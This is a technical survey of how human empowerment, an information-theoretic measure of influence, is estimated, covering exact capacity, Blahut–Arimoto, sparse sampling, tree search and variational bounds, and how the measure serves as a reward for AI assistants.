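# Estimating human empowerment: which action sequences to count, and what an assistant is then rewarded for

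## What empowerment measures and what an estimate needs

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence its own future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a motive for robots and simulated animals that a designer would not have to rewrite for every new task, and they summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". A prisoner in a cell has less empowerment than a walker at a crossroads, whatever either of them wants. This independence from goals later attracted researchers who build AI assistants, because an assistant that raises a person's empowerment might help that person without first finding out what they want.

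Nobody can compute empowerment exactly outside small or very regular worlds. Practical methods must make assumptions about which action sequences to count and how much weight to give each, and two methods with different assumptions can give different answers about which of two situations leaves a person better off.

### States, actions and bits

The usual setting is a world that moves in steps. A *state* $s$ describes the whole situation at one moment, including where the person stands, which doors are open, and where the boxes are. An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do in one step, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

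*Entropy* measures uncertainty about a random quantity $X$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. *Mutual information* is the amount by which uncertainty about $Y$ falls, on average, once an observer learns $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Mutual information is zero when $X$ has no effect on $Y$ and no other connection with it. It is also zero when $X$ never varies, so a person who always does the same thing transmits no information through their actions, even if those actions matter a great deal.

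Engineers use mutual information to rate communication channels. A channel, such as a noisy telephone line, is a set of probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ that the signal $y$ arrives when the sender transmits $x$. The sender chooses how often to transmit each signal, and the *capacity* of the channel is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve this way. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity depends only on the channel, while mutual information also depends on these frequencies.

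Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the message and the world as the line. What arrives at the far end is the state some number of steps later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a state $s$ over $T$ steps as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid s)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

The distribution over which the maximum is taken is called the *probing distribution*. It is used only to compute the score, not to choose the agent's actions. A robot at a crossroads scores highly because it could go four ways, even if it then stands still. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the early work, therefore describes the measure as one of potential influence. The maximised quantity is called *potential empowerment* when it needs to be distinguished from *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information under the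 policy an agent actually follows. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction through the literature.

### Counting outcomes in a world without noise

If the world contains no chance, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one final state. Knowing the actions then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so $H(S_T \mid A_1,\dots,A_T, s) = 0$ and the mutual information reduces to $H(S_T \mid s)$. For $N$ reachable states this entropy is largest when all $N$ are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that: pick one sequence for each reachable state and give each of those sequences the probability $1/N$. Hence

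$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in $T$ steps.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an endless square grid on which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. After $n$ steps it can be in any of $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells. That makes 5 cells after one step and 61 after five, or 2.32 and 5.93 bits of empowerment. The number of action sequences grows far faster than the number of cells. The $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences of five actions all end in one of the same 61 cells.

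When noise makes the outcomes of different action sequences overlap, counting outcomes no longer works. Channel capacity then gives something like an effective number of outcomes. The standard way to compute it in small worlds is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly shifts probability towards the sequences whose outcomes are most distinct from those of the others.

### One door and three idle actions

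Suppose a person in a closed room has four possible actions. One opens the door and the other three change nothing. With a horizon of one step, there are two possible outcomes, door open and door shut, so the empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

Now let $q$ be the probability that the probing distribution puts on the door action. The mutual information is

$$-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $q = 1/2$. The remaining half can fall on the three idle actions in any proportion, since they are interchangeable. Uniform sampling puts only a quarter on the door, and the result is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.415 = 0.81$ bits. Someone who wants to leave and therefore opens the door every time has $q = 1$ and scores zero.

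The shortfall of 0.19 bits grows with the number of idle actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Uniform sampling yields about 0.08 bits, while the capacity is 1 bit. Longer horizons can cause a similar shortfall. In another of the paper's examples, two actions available in a state have distinct results, but many longer sequences from that state reach a dead end. Under uniform sampling, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps. Under the maximising distribution it stays at 2, because that distribution gives the redundant sequences no weight.

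### The choices behind an estimate

An estimator needs access to the channel, either through a model of how the world responds or through recorded or simulated trials. Records of behaviour can mislead. For example, people carry umbrellas on days when the streets later get wet, so the mutual information between umbrellas and wet streets is positive even though umbrellas don't make streets wet. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, which means setting the action and then observing what follows. Whoever builds the estimator must also settle four things.

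An estimate needs a **horizon**, the number of steps after which the future state is read. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room with walls one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in a maze of 100 cells can reach every cell from every other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the score gives no reason to prefer one cell over another. Some later methods draw the horizon at random, with nearer times more likely, which avoids a sharp cut-off but still requires choosing a typical time scale.

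Actions can also be **open-loop**, where the agent settles the whole sequence in advance, or **closed-loop**, where the agent can respond to the states along the way. For example, a coin flip might decide whether the wiring between a panel's buttons and its two lamps is normal or reversed. A person who must choose a button before seeing the wiring has no influence over which lamp comes on, and scores 0 bits. A person who sees the wiring first can light either lamp, and scores 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) observe in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because a fixed sequence is a policy that doesn't depend on the states observed. The two are equal in a world without chance. Most early work used the open-loop form because it is much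 easier to compute.

An estimate also needs a choice of which **features of the future state** count. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid and let the agent push it. If the future state includes the box's position, five-step empowerment ranges from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits close to it, because the agent can leave the box in different places. If the future state includes only the agent's own position, empowerment in the same world is 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box. The estimate therefore ignores influence over any feature the designer leaves out, even one that people care about, and fully counts influence over a trivial feature if the designer includes it.

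The remaining choice is the **probing distribution**. Some methods search for the maximising one. Others fix a distribution beforehand, for instance a uniform one, and report the mutual information it yields. Any fixed distribution gives a lower bound on capacity, since capacity is the largest value over all distributions and the fixed one is among them. (Closed-loop behaviour gives a bound on closed-loop capacity, which may lie above the open-loop figure.)

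The bound holds only if the mutual information is exact. In a room where chance alone decides what happens, the true empowerment is zero, but an estimator that tries ten action sequences and sees ten different final states counts them as ten options, or 3.3 bits.

A lower bound on capacity can rank states in the wrong order even when it is computed exactly. Suppose that, in a second room, two of the four actions switch a lamp on and two switch it off, and each action fails once in a hundred times. Capacity and uniform sampling both give this room 0.92 bits. The room with the door has a capacity of 1 bit, but uniform sampling gives it only 0.81, so it ranks below the lamp room when it should rank above it. For a system that chooses between states, the ranking matters more than the size of the error in either estimate.

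### Empowerment as an assistant's reward

With an assistant in the room, the next state depends on two actions, the human's $a_h$ and the assistant's $a_r$. The human's channel is what remains after averaging over what the assistant does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write it as

$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the assistant's policy. If the assistant changes its policy, the same human action can have different consequences, and so the human's empowerment changes too. An assistant that holds the door shut in the one-door room cuts the person's score from 1 bit to 0. Oddly, so does one that opens the door itself at every step, if the door is the only feature that counts and the horizon is a single step, because the person's action again makes no difference. With a longer horizon and the person's own position included, the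 open door counts in their favour.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Salge and Polani for the idea of giving an AI agent the task of empowering its human user. Du and colleagues turn the idea into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

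Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human. The original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of empowerment. Because the assistant maximises a sum over time, it can spend several steps clearing an obstacle to open up options later. Du and colleagues describe a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, but also opening A and D adds nothing.

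The older approach is goal inference. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats assistance as a game in which human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate goal, updates it after each human action (as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026)) and acts on those probabilities. This works well when the candidates are few and include the right one. It can fail when the true goal is missing from the list or when people do not behave as the robot's model predicts. The robot may then open door B for someone who wants door C. Large goal sets are now feasible in principle, since *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier studies had around ten or fewer. An empowerment-based assistant does not need a list of goals, but it does need some distribution over action sequences.

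That distribution is hard to choose because *human-relevant action sequences*, those a person would take to pursue a goal they might have, are a tiny fraction of all sequences. On the open grid there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. Suppose a person's possible goals are the cells within reach, and that they walk to the chosen cell by any shortest route and then wait there. Only about 8.4 million sequences fit that description, roughly one in 11 million. The true share is larger because real people dawdle and change their minds, but a uniformly random sequence still doesn't resemble a walk to a destination. It typically ends about four cells from where it began, although 20 actions could take the person 20 cells away.

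Searching for the maximising distribution gives distant cells their due weight, but it gives the same weight to outcomes that nobody would pursue. A tray of a thousand loose beads has far more distinguishable arrangements than a front door. If the bead positions count as features of the state, an assistant that maximises capacity over a long enough horizon would hand over the tray rather than unlock the door. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead takes the distribution from the person's current behaviour, on the view that people should gain power to reach the states they desire, not all states.

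## 2005 to 2014: exact capacity and sampled action sequences

The first empowerment calculations included every possible action sequence, which was practical because the worlds were tiny. To support the idea of an all-purpose motive, Klyubin and colleagues pointed to chimpanzees with high status, people who accumulate money, and Othello players who try to keep many legal moves available. Each of these advantages serves many purposes, so it makes sense to seek it even before knowing what to do. Klyubin and colleagues hypothesized that a score of this kind helps individuals survive and so speeds up evolution.

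Their channel ends at the agent's own sensor, so influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows where it is starting from. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, give the example of an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions. If it knows its coordinates, its four actions lead to four predictable readings and its empowerment is 2 bits, but if it has no idea where it is, it can't predict any reading and its empowerment is 0 bits. Most experiments of this period avoided the problem by assuming that the agent sees everything.

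### The first small worlds

A box that the agent can push raises the empowerment of the cells around it. When Klyubin and colleagues fixed the box in place, it lowered the empowerment of nearby cells because it blocked some routes. Five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits (61 reachable cells) far from the box and 5.86 bits (58 cells) near it. The researchers had changed only the rules of the world, not the formula, and they regarded this as the main attraction of the measure. A designer who wrote the score by hand would have had to specify whether boxes are useful or in the way.

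Their other world was a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of one step, empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or turn back, to 2.32 bits in a cell with no walls. With ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or roughly 23 to 85 reachable cells. Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Calculating that distance requires a map of the whole maze, but calculating ten-step empowerment requires only a map of the cells within ten steps.

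The two measures would diverge if a predator entered the maze. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so that a dead agent has zero empowerment. A well-connected cell near a predator would then score lower, although its distances to other cells would stay the same. They did not test this case, and their paper maps the scores of locations without letting an agent act on them. It therefore supports the claim that the measure picks out intuitively interesting places, but not yet the claim that following it leads to useful behaviour.

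### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Both worlds were deterministic, so counting reachable states was enough. In a stochastic world, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the weights on action sequences that maximize mutual information. Jung and colleagues described its use for computing empowerment. In the notation below, $p_i$ is the weight on sequence $i$ and $p(y \mid i)$ is the probability that it leads to outcome $y$.

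1. Give all $N$ sequences the same weight, $p_i = 1/N$.
2. Compute how often each outcome would occur under the current weights: $p(y) = \sum_i p_i\, p(y \mid i)$.
3. For each sequence, compute how far its outcomes stand out from this average:

$$d_i = \sum_y p(y \mid i)\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid i)}{p(y)}$$

4. Multiply each weight by $2^{d_i}$, then divide all of them by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
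5. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimate, $\sum_i p_i d_i$, hardly changes any more.

Suppose there are two actions. Action 1 always leads to outcome A, and action 2 leads to A or B with equal chance. Under equal weights A occurs with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, so

$$d_1 = \log_2\frac{1}{0.75} = 0.415, \qquad d_2 = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} = 0.208$$

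Action 1 has the larger $d_i$. Multiplying the weights by $2^{d_i}$ gives $0.5 \times 1.333 = 0.667$ for action 1 and $0.5 \times 1.155 = 0.577$ for action 2, which add up to 1.244. Dividing by this sum gives action 1 a weight of 0.536 and action 2 a weight of 0.464.

The same numbers give upper and lower bounds on the capacity. It can't exceed the largest $d_i$, which is 0.415 bits, because under the best possible weights the average of the $d_i$ is at least the capacity, and an average can't exceed its largest member. It is at least $\log_2 1.244 = 0.315$ bits, because the new weights achieve at least that much. A second round lowers the weight of action 2 to 0.441 and narrows the bounds to 0.319 and 0.381 bits. The weights converge to 0.6 and 0.4, and the capacity to 0.322 bits. At that point $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal, so shifting weight from one action to the other brings no further gain.

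Action 2 gets substantial weight because it is the only way to produce B, but less than half because its result often looks like action 1's. Equal weights would have given 0.311 bits, only slightly less than the capacity. The loss was much larger in the room with one door and three idle actions, where it came from redundant actions rather than noise.

Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, a taxi on a grid of 25 cells. The taxi can drive in four directions, pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off. One move in five goes in a random direction. The six actions give only 216 three-step sequences. Scores range from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits, with low scores in the corners and high scores in the centre. A corner's score rises when a passenger is waiting there, and the destination's score rises once the passenger is on board,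 because the taxi can then do something there that is impossible elsewhere. These places also matter for the taxi's job, although the calculation contains no information about that job. Part of the rise at the destination occurs because the simulation returns the taxi to the centre after each delivery, which gives it an extra way to change its position.

### Why longer sequences defeat exact computation

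The algorithm stores a weight and a set of outcome probabilities for every sequence. If the agent has $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions at each step, the number of sequences over $T$ steps is

$$N = |\mathcal{A}|^T$$

Four actions over 14 steps make 268 million sequences. Twelve actions make 61.9 billion sequences over 10 steps and about 15 quadrillion over 15. Each extra step multiplies the work by the number of actions, so with twelve actions, a computer a thousand times faster would extend the horizon by fewer than three steps.

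Researchers still compute exact capacity in 2026, but only in models small enough to list every action sequence. In larger models, they have to leave sequences out or treat many of them as one. This seems less drastic given that there are usually far fewer outcomes than sequences. In one of the puzzles described below, the 268 million sequences lead to only 229 states.

### Continuous states

A pendulum's angle and speed vary continuously, so its states cannot be listed. This causes a problem even when there are few action sequences. Without noise, slightly different pushes lead to slightly different angles, so each of the $N$ sequences has its own outcome and every state gets the maximum score, $\log_2 N$. Jung and colleagues therefore add a small amount of random noise to each outcome, which can represent the limited precision of a sensor or motor. Nearby outcomes then overlap and no longer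 count as fully distinct.

The sum over outcomes in step 3 becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. Jung and colleagues replace it with an average over random draws, which is the *Monte Carlo* part of their method. For each sequence $i$ they draw $M$ outcomes $x_1,\dots,x_M$ from the distribution that the model predicts, and compute

$$d_i \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log_2 \frac{p(x_j \mid i)}{\sum_k p_k\, p(x_j \mid k)}$$

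The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The method samples outcomes but still includes every sequence. It compares each draw with the predictions for all the other sequences, so the work per round grows with $N^2 M$. With 125 sequences and 200 draws, that is about 3 million operations.

To keep $N$ small, they allowed only a few force levels. In two of their three tests, they also held each action constant for four simulation steps, which quadrupled the time covered without adding sequences. These restrictions lower the score of a state whose advantages depend on finer or faster control than the allowed actions provide.

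The tests used simulated physical systems with known dynamics. At each moment the controller computed the empowerment of the state each action would lead to and took the action with the highest score. The first system was a pendulum hanging from a motor too weak to lift it in one movement. Jung and colleagues found that a controller following three-step empowerment swung the pendulum back and forth until it stood upright, and then kept it there. The result was close to that of an optimal controller given the explicit goal of standing the pendulum up quickly. An upright pendulum scores highly because small pushes can send it in very different directions.

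The second system was a bicycle that falls over unless its rider steers and shifts weight. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment. The controller kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and many of the failures began in positions from which recovery was physically impossible. One failure near the limit came from the Monte Carlo estimate, and drawing more samples eliminated it. The third system was an acrobot, a jointed arm resembling a gymnast on a bar who can bend only at the hips. With a horizon of five steps, it swung up into a handstand and balanced there.

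These results are impressive for a score that contains no goal, but the designers also used their knowledge of the goal in setting up the experiments. For the acrobot, one of the three available actions was a balancing routine from a controller designed for the handstand. Jung and colleagues also chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. They set the noise by trial and error and had no general rule for choosing its level. With too little noise all sequences look distinct, and with too much they look the same. The aim in all three tasks is also to keep something from falling, and Jung and colleagues consider empowerment particularly suited to tasks in which the system has to stay "alive".

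If the dynamics are unknown, the controller must learn a model from experience. Jung and colleagues do this with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Where the model is uncertain, they raise the score towards its maximum of $\log_2 N$ so that the agent explores. This is sensible for a robot that is learning about its surroundings, but an assistant that scored a person's situation this way would favour situations it knew little about.

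Researchers soon developed faster approximations, including one that treats the channel as linear with Gaussian noise, and from 2015 they turned to learned bounds for larger systems. For worlds with discrete states, researchers worked on choosing which action sequences to count.

### Keeping one sequence per group

Tom Anthony, working with Polani and Nehaniv, began from the idea that an agent with limited memory can't consider thousands of plans. In 2009 they introduced *impoverished empowerment*, which allows the agent to retain only a fixed number of action sequences. Their paper *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* describes the procedure and extends it.

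The procedure first runs Blahut–Arimoto on all action sequences of a short horizon, typically fewer than six steps. It then sorts the sequences into a chosen number of groups using the *information bottleneck*, a method for compressing one variable while keeping its information about another. This method is designed to lose as little information as possible about where the agent ends up, so sequences that lead to the same state fall into the same group. Finally, the procedure keeps the sequence in each group that contributes most to the mutual information and discards the rest.

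In a grid with walls and a doorway, Anthony and colleagues reduced the 4,096 possible six-step sequences to four. These four fanned out from the starting point, and very often one of them went through the doorway. They usually ended in cells that only one sequence reaches. On an open grid, for example, the only way to reach the cell six steps due north is to go north six times, while nearer cells can be reached by many routes. The selection therefore favours distant cells with a single route over cells that are easy to reach. Anthony and colleagues leave open whether this is desirable.

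The groups were also partly arbitrary. If there are fewer groups than reachable states, some groups must combine sequences with different end states, and without noise, nothing in the channel indicates which states are similar. Noise improved the grouping. If an agent sometimes lands in a neighbouring cell, sequences that end near each other have overlapping outcomes, and the overlap indicates which end states are similar.

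A related shortcut builds the sequences one step at a time and keeps only one sequence per reachable state after each step. In a world without chance, this loses nothing, because two sequences that lead to the same state have the same continuations. On the open grid with five actions, the twentieth step requires checking 3,805 sequences instead of 95 trillion. In noisy worlds, the outcomes of different sequences overlap only partly, and the shortcut can drop sequences that matter, including those that pass through the noisier areas.

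### Soft horizons and strategic affinity

Counting states at a fixed horizon ignores what happens afterwards. An agent that can reach ten cells, nine of which are traps, gets the same score as an agent that can reach ten open cells. *Soft-horizon empowerment* addresses this with a second horizon. After the first $n$ steps, it follows every possible continuation for another $m$ steps, and it assigns to each initial sequence the average of what those continuations lead to:

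$$p(s_{t+n+m} \mid a^n) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|^m}\sum_{a^m} p(s_{t+n+m} \mid a^n, a^m)$$

Here $a^n$ is the initial sequence, $a^m$ is a continuation, and all continuations have equal weight. Anthony and colleagues call the overlap between two such distributions *strategic affinity*. Suppose an agent on an open grid takes one step and then a second step at random. After going north, it can end up two cells north, to the north-east, to the north-west, or back at the start. After going east, it can end up two cells east, to the north-east, to the south-east, or back at the start. The futures of north and east therefore overlap by half, while those of north and south overlap by a quarter because they share only the starting cell. Since north and east are more closely related, the information bottleneck now favours putting them in one group. Anthony and colleagues regard each group as a strategy.

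The method keeps one initial sequence from each group, the one expected to allow the most influence later. It computes the capacity over all $n + m$ steps and adds up the contributions of all continuations of each initial sequence. If an initial sequence ends in a trap, its continuations all lead to the same outcome, so together they contribute no more than a single outcome would. States near a wall score lower for the same reason, and open positions score higher.

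Anthony and colleagues tried this in a puzzle based on Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. In the first version, a box stood in front of a doorway, with no target or goal. They expected that a human player told to prepare for an unknown task would begin by clearing the door. With $n = 4$ and $m = 3$, the method had to choose two of the 256 possible sequences. Over 1,000 runs, 95% of the selected sequences pushed the box either to one side of the door or into the doorway.

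When they lengthened the second horizon to five steps, the selected sequence instead left the player below the box, with the door still blocked, in 93% of cases. From there the player could reach 38 states, because the box could still go left or right, compared with 31 once the box had moved aside. The result with the shorter horizon matched what they thought a person would do, but the result with the longer horizon did not. An open door and a box that could go either way are both measured by the number of distinguishable states they make available, and here the box offered more.

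The second puzzle had three boxes, each in a small room where one wrong push could make it impossible to retrieve. Of the 268 million 14-step sequences, Anthony and colleagues count only 13 that fully recover a box: six for each of the two upper boxes and one for the lower box.

They let the method keep four sequences and repeated the test 100 times. It fully recovered the three boxes in 81%, 43% and 69% of runs, respectively, and recovered all three in the same run 35% of the time. The box it recovered least often was the one that the player couldn't bring all the way through its doorway in 14 steps.

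Their last test was a version of Pac-Man with three ghosts and no points, in which the player dies when a ghost catches it. Without a second horizon, looking further ahead did not improve survival, because a future in which the player is dead counted as one reachable state, just like a future in which it has escaped. A second horizon of one step was enough to make the player flee, and each further step lengthened its survival. The player also tended to wait until a ghost was directly behind it. A ghost in that position moves predictably, which increases the player's control over what happens next. Anthony and colleagues doubt that a human would find this strategy intuitive.

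In another experiment, the player stood on a wall between two rooms and could drop into either one, but not climb back. Using the method, the player entered the two rooms about equally often. When Anthony and colleagues scrambled the eastern room's controls in half of all runs, the player entered the western room every time. With a simpler algorithm that counted the available moves, the player still entered the eastern room in about a quarter of runs. The preference for the western room depends on open-loop actions. The controls stay the same within a run, so a player who watched the result of a first step could often work out which rule applied and regain control.

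With the second horizon, the amount of computation again grows exponentially, now with $m$. Anthony and colleagues mention a variant that reduces the computation by weighting the continuations equally throughout, but its forecasts are less accurate.

### Sparse sampling

Salge, Glackin and Polani used a simpler method, *sparse sampling*. It draws a fixed number of action sequences at random, runs each one through a model of the world, counts the different end states and takes the logarithm of that count. It works only in deterministic worlds, where reaching a state once proves that the agent can reach it reliably.

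This differs from computing the mutual information under uniform weights. In the room with one door, uniform weights give 0.81 bits. Ten randomly drawn actions will include both the door and an idle action 94% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly 1 bit. The random draw serves only to discover outcomes, and every outcome it discovers counts in full. The errors come from outcomes that it misses. If a random sequence leads to state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the expected number of states found after $m$ draws is

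$$\sum_s \left[1 - (1 - p(s))^m\right]$$

Suppose there are ten reachable states. If all are equally likely, 50 draws reach 9.95 on average. If one state has a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, 100 draws reach only about 6.7 on average, so the estimate is about 2.7 bits instead of 3.3. Salge, Glackin and Polani compared the formula with simulations of five such distributions and found that it followed the general trend.

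Sampling therefore favors states from which many sequences lead to each outcome over states whose outcomes require a precise series of moves. Salge and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an outcome with many routes to it can still be reached if one is blocked. Distant outcomes also tend to drop out of the count before near ones, which makes the horizon a less abrupt cutoff. The randomness can also get an agent out of a position where every available action appears to make things worse.

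They tested the method in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions, including picking up, placing and destroying blocks. Before each move, it estimated the empowerment of every possible next state from 1,000 random sequences of 15 steps, counting only its own final position as the outcome. An agent that could climb one block dug down and used the earth to build staircases. One that could fly cleared a shaft through the middle of the world. One that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

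The non-climbing agent's score still included positions at the bottom of such holes, because the agent could have dug one. The estimate therefore counted options that would have destroyed most of the agent's other options. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed measure called *sustainable empowerment*, which counts only states from which the agent can return. An assistant that scored people by the simpler count would treat being able to walk into a trap as a benefit to them.

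Sparse sampling requires only a simulator and a random number generator. Du and colleagues later adapted the method for assistants by measuring the variance of the sampled end states instead of counting them.

### Tree search

Randomly sampled action sequences can miss a large area that is reachable only by a specific series of moves. Suppose an agent stands on a small platform surrounded by lava, and a narrow bridge leads to a much larger area. Crossing it takes four particular moves. With twelve actions per step, only one in 20,736 random sequences begins with those moves, although nearly everyone who wanted something on the other side would begin that way. A sample of a thousand sequences will usually contain no crossing, and the large area then adds nothing to the empowerment estimate.

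Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, direct the sampling towards openings that have already produced new outcomes. They arrange the sequences as a tree in which each branch is an action, and they record at every branching point which end states the search has found beyond it. To decide which branch $c$ to explore next, they use a rule from game-playing programs known as UCT (upper confidence bound applied to trees):

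$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{|S_c|}{v_c} + 0.01\sqrt{\frac{\log v_{\text{root}}}{v_c}}$$

where $|S_c|$ is the number of different end states found through the branch, $v_c$ the number of visits to it, and $v_{\text{root}}$ the number of visits to the starting point. The first term favours branches that have yielded many states per visit, and the second favours branches that the search has neglected. When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the most end states behind it.

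They also tried three changes. A novelty bonus favours branches that lead to states which no neighbouring branch has reached. Full branching tries every possible action at the last step instead of one. Aggregated empowerment also counts the states that the agent passes through on the way, so a sequence that ends in death after visiting many states scores higher than one that ends in death at once. This changes what the score measures, because it now includes positions that the agent can pass through while falling but can't occupy at the horizon.

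To test the methods against a known answer, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds and computed four-step empowerment exhaustively, which took 22,621 calls to the simulator. They gave each method a fraction of that budget and compared its choice of action with the best one. At the smallest budgets, random sampling and plain tree search did no better than an agent acting at random, which chose the best action about a quarter of the time. Full branching and aggregated empowerment already helped at these budgets. The novelty bonus began to help after the search had tried every action at least once. Near the full budget, plain random sampling caught up with the methods that lacked full branching.

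In the bridge test, Salge and colleagues extended the horizon to ten steps and allowed 10,000 simulator calls. The agent started towards the bridge in 2 of 100 runs with random sampling, fewer than 5 with tree search without the changes, and 52 with all three changes. Exhaustive calculation was impossible at this horizon, so the judgement that heading for the bridge is correct rests on the far side offering much more room. Salge and colleagues leave open whether the mathematical guarantees behind UCT carry over to counting states.

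## From 2015: learned estimators for large and continuous systems

Random sampling and tree search both need a simulator that can restart from any state, and both treat two end states as the same only if they match exactly. A robot with a camera usually has no such simulator, and it rarely records the same image twice. From 2015, researchers therefore trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from trials. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaced the capacity with a lower bound that requires only examples of which outcomes followed which actions.

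### Reconstructing the actions from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, so instead of asking how well the actions predict the outcome, one can ask how well the outcome identifies the actions. With $A$ for the whole action sequence and $S'$ for the final state,

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s)$$

The first term is the entropy of the probing distribution, which Mohamed and Rezende call the *source* and write as $\omega(a\mid s)$. The second term depends on $p(a\mid s,s')$, the probability that the agent carried out sequence $a$, given that it started in $s$ and ended in $s'$. In a large world this probability is unknown, so they train a network $q(a\mid s,s')$, the *decoder*, to approximate it.

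The average difference between $\log p$ and $\log q$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(A\mid s,S')] - \mathbb{E}[\log q(A\mid s,S')] \ge 0$$

Since $H(A\mid S',s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(A\mid s,S')]$, putting $q$ in place of $p$ can only lower the result:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \ge H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(A\mid s,S')]$$

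The shortfall equals the average divergence and is zero when the decoder is exact. The world's transition probabilities enter only through the average, so running trials and averaging the results is enough.

In the room with one door and three idle actions, suppose the source gives the door action a probability of 1/2 and each idle action 1/6. Its entropy is 1.79 bits. An exact decoder assigns probability 1 to the door action when the door is open and 1/3 to each idle action when the door is shut. The average of $\log_2 q$ is −0.79, so the bound is 1 bit, which is the true empowerment.

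### Training the decoder and the source

In each round the agent draws an action sequence from the source, carries it out, and records the start and end states. Training then adjusts the decoder to give that sequence a higher probability. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a network to label photographs.

For a fixed decoder, the best source has a simple form:

$$\omega^*(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad u(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\ln q(a\mid s,S')], \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a e^{\beta u(s,a)}$$

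The source gives more weight to sequences that the decoder recovers more reliably from their outcomes. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the source concentrates on such sequences, and $\beta = 1$ corresponds to the bound above. Substituting $\omega^*$ gives an estimate of $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

In the room with one door, a decoder trained on uniformly random actions gives $e^u = 1$ for the door action and $1/3$ for each idle action, which add up to $Z = 2$. The new source therefore puts half its weight on the door, and the estimate is $\ln 2$ nats, or 1 bit. Mohamed and Rezende show that in any deterministic world, one such update from a uniform source reaches the maximising distribution. The update weights each sequence in inverse proportion to the number of sequences that share its outcome. They also show that with an exact decoder and $\beta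 = 1$, the updates are the same as those of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

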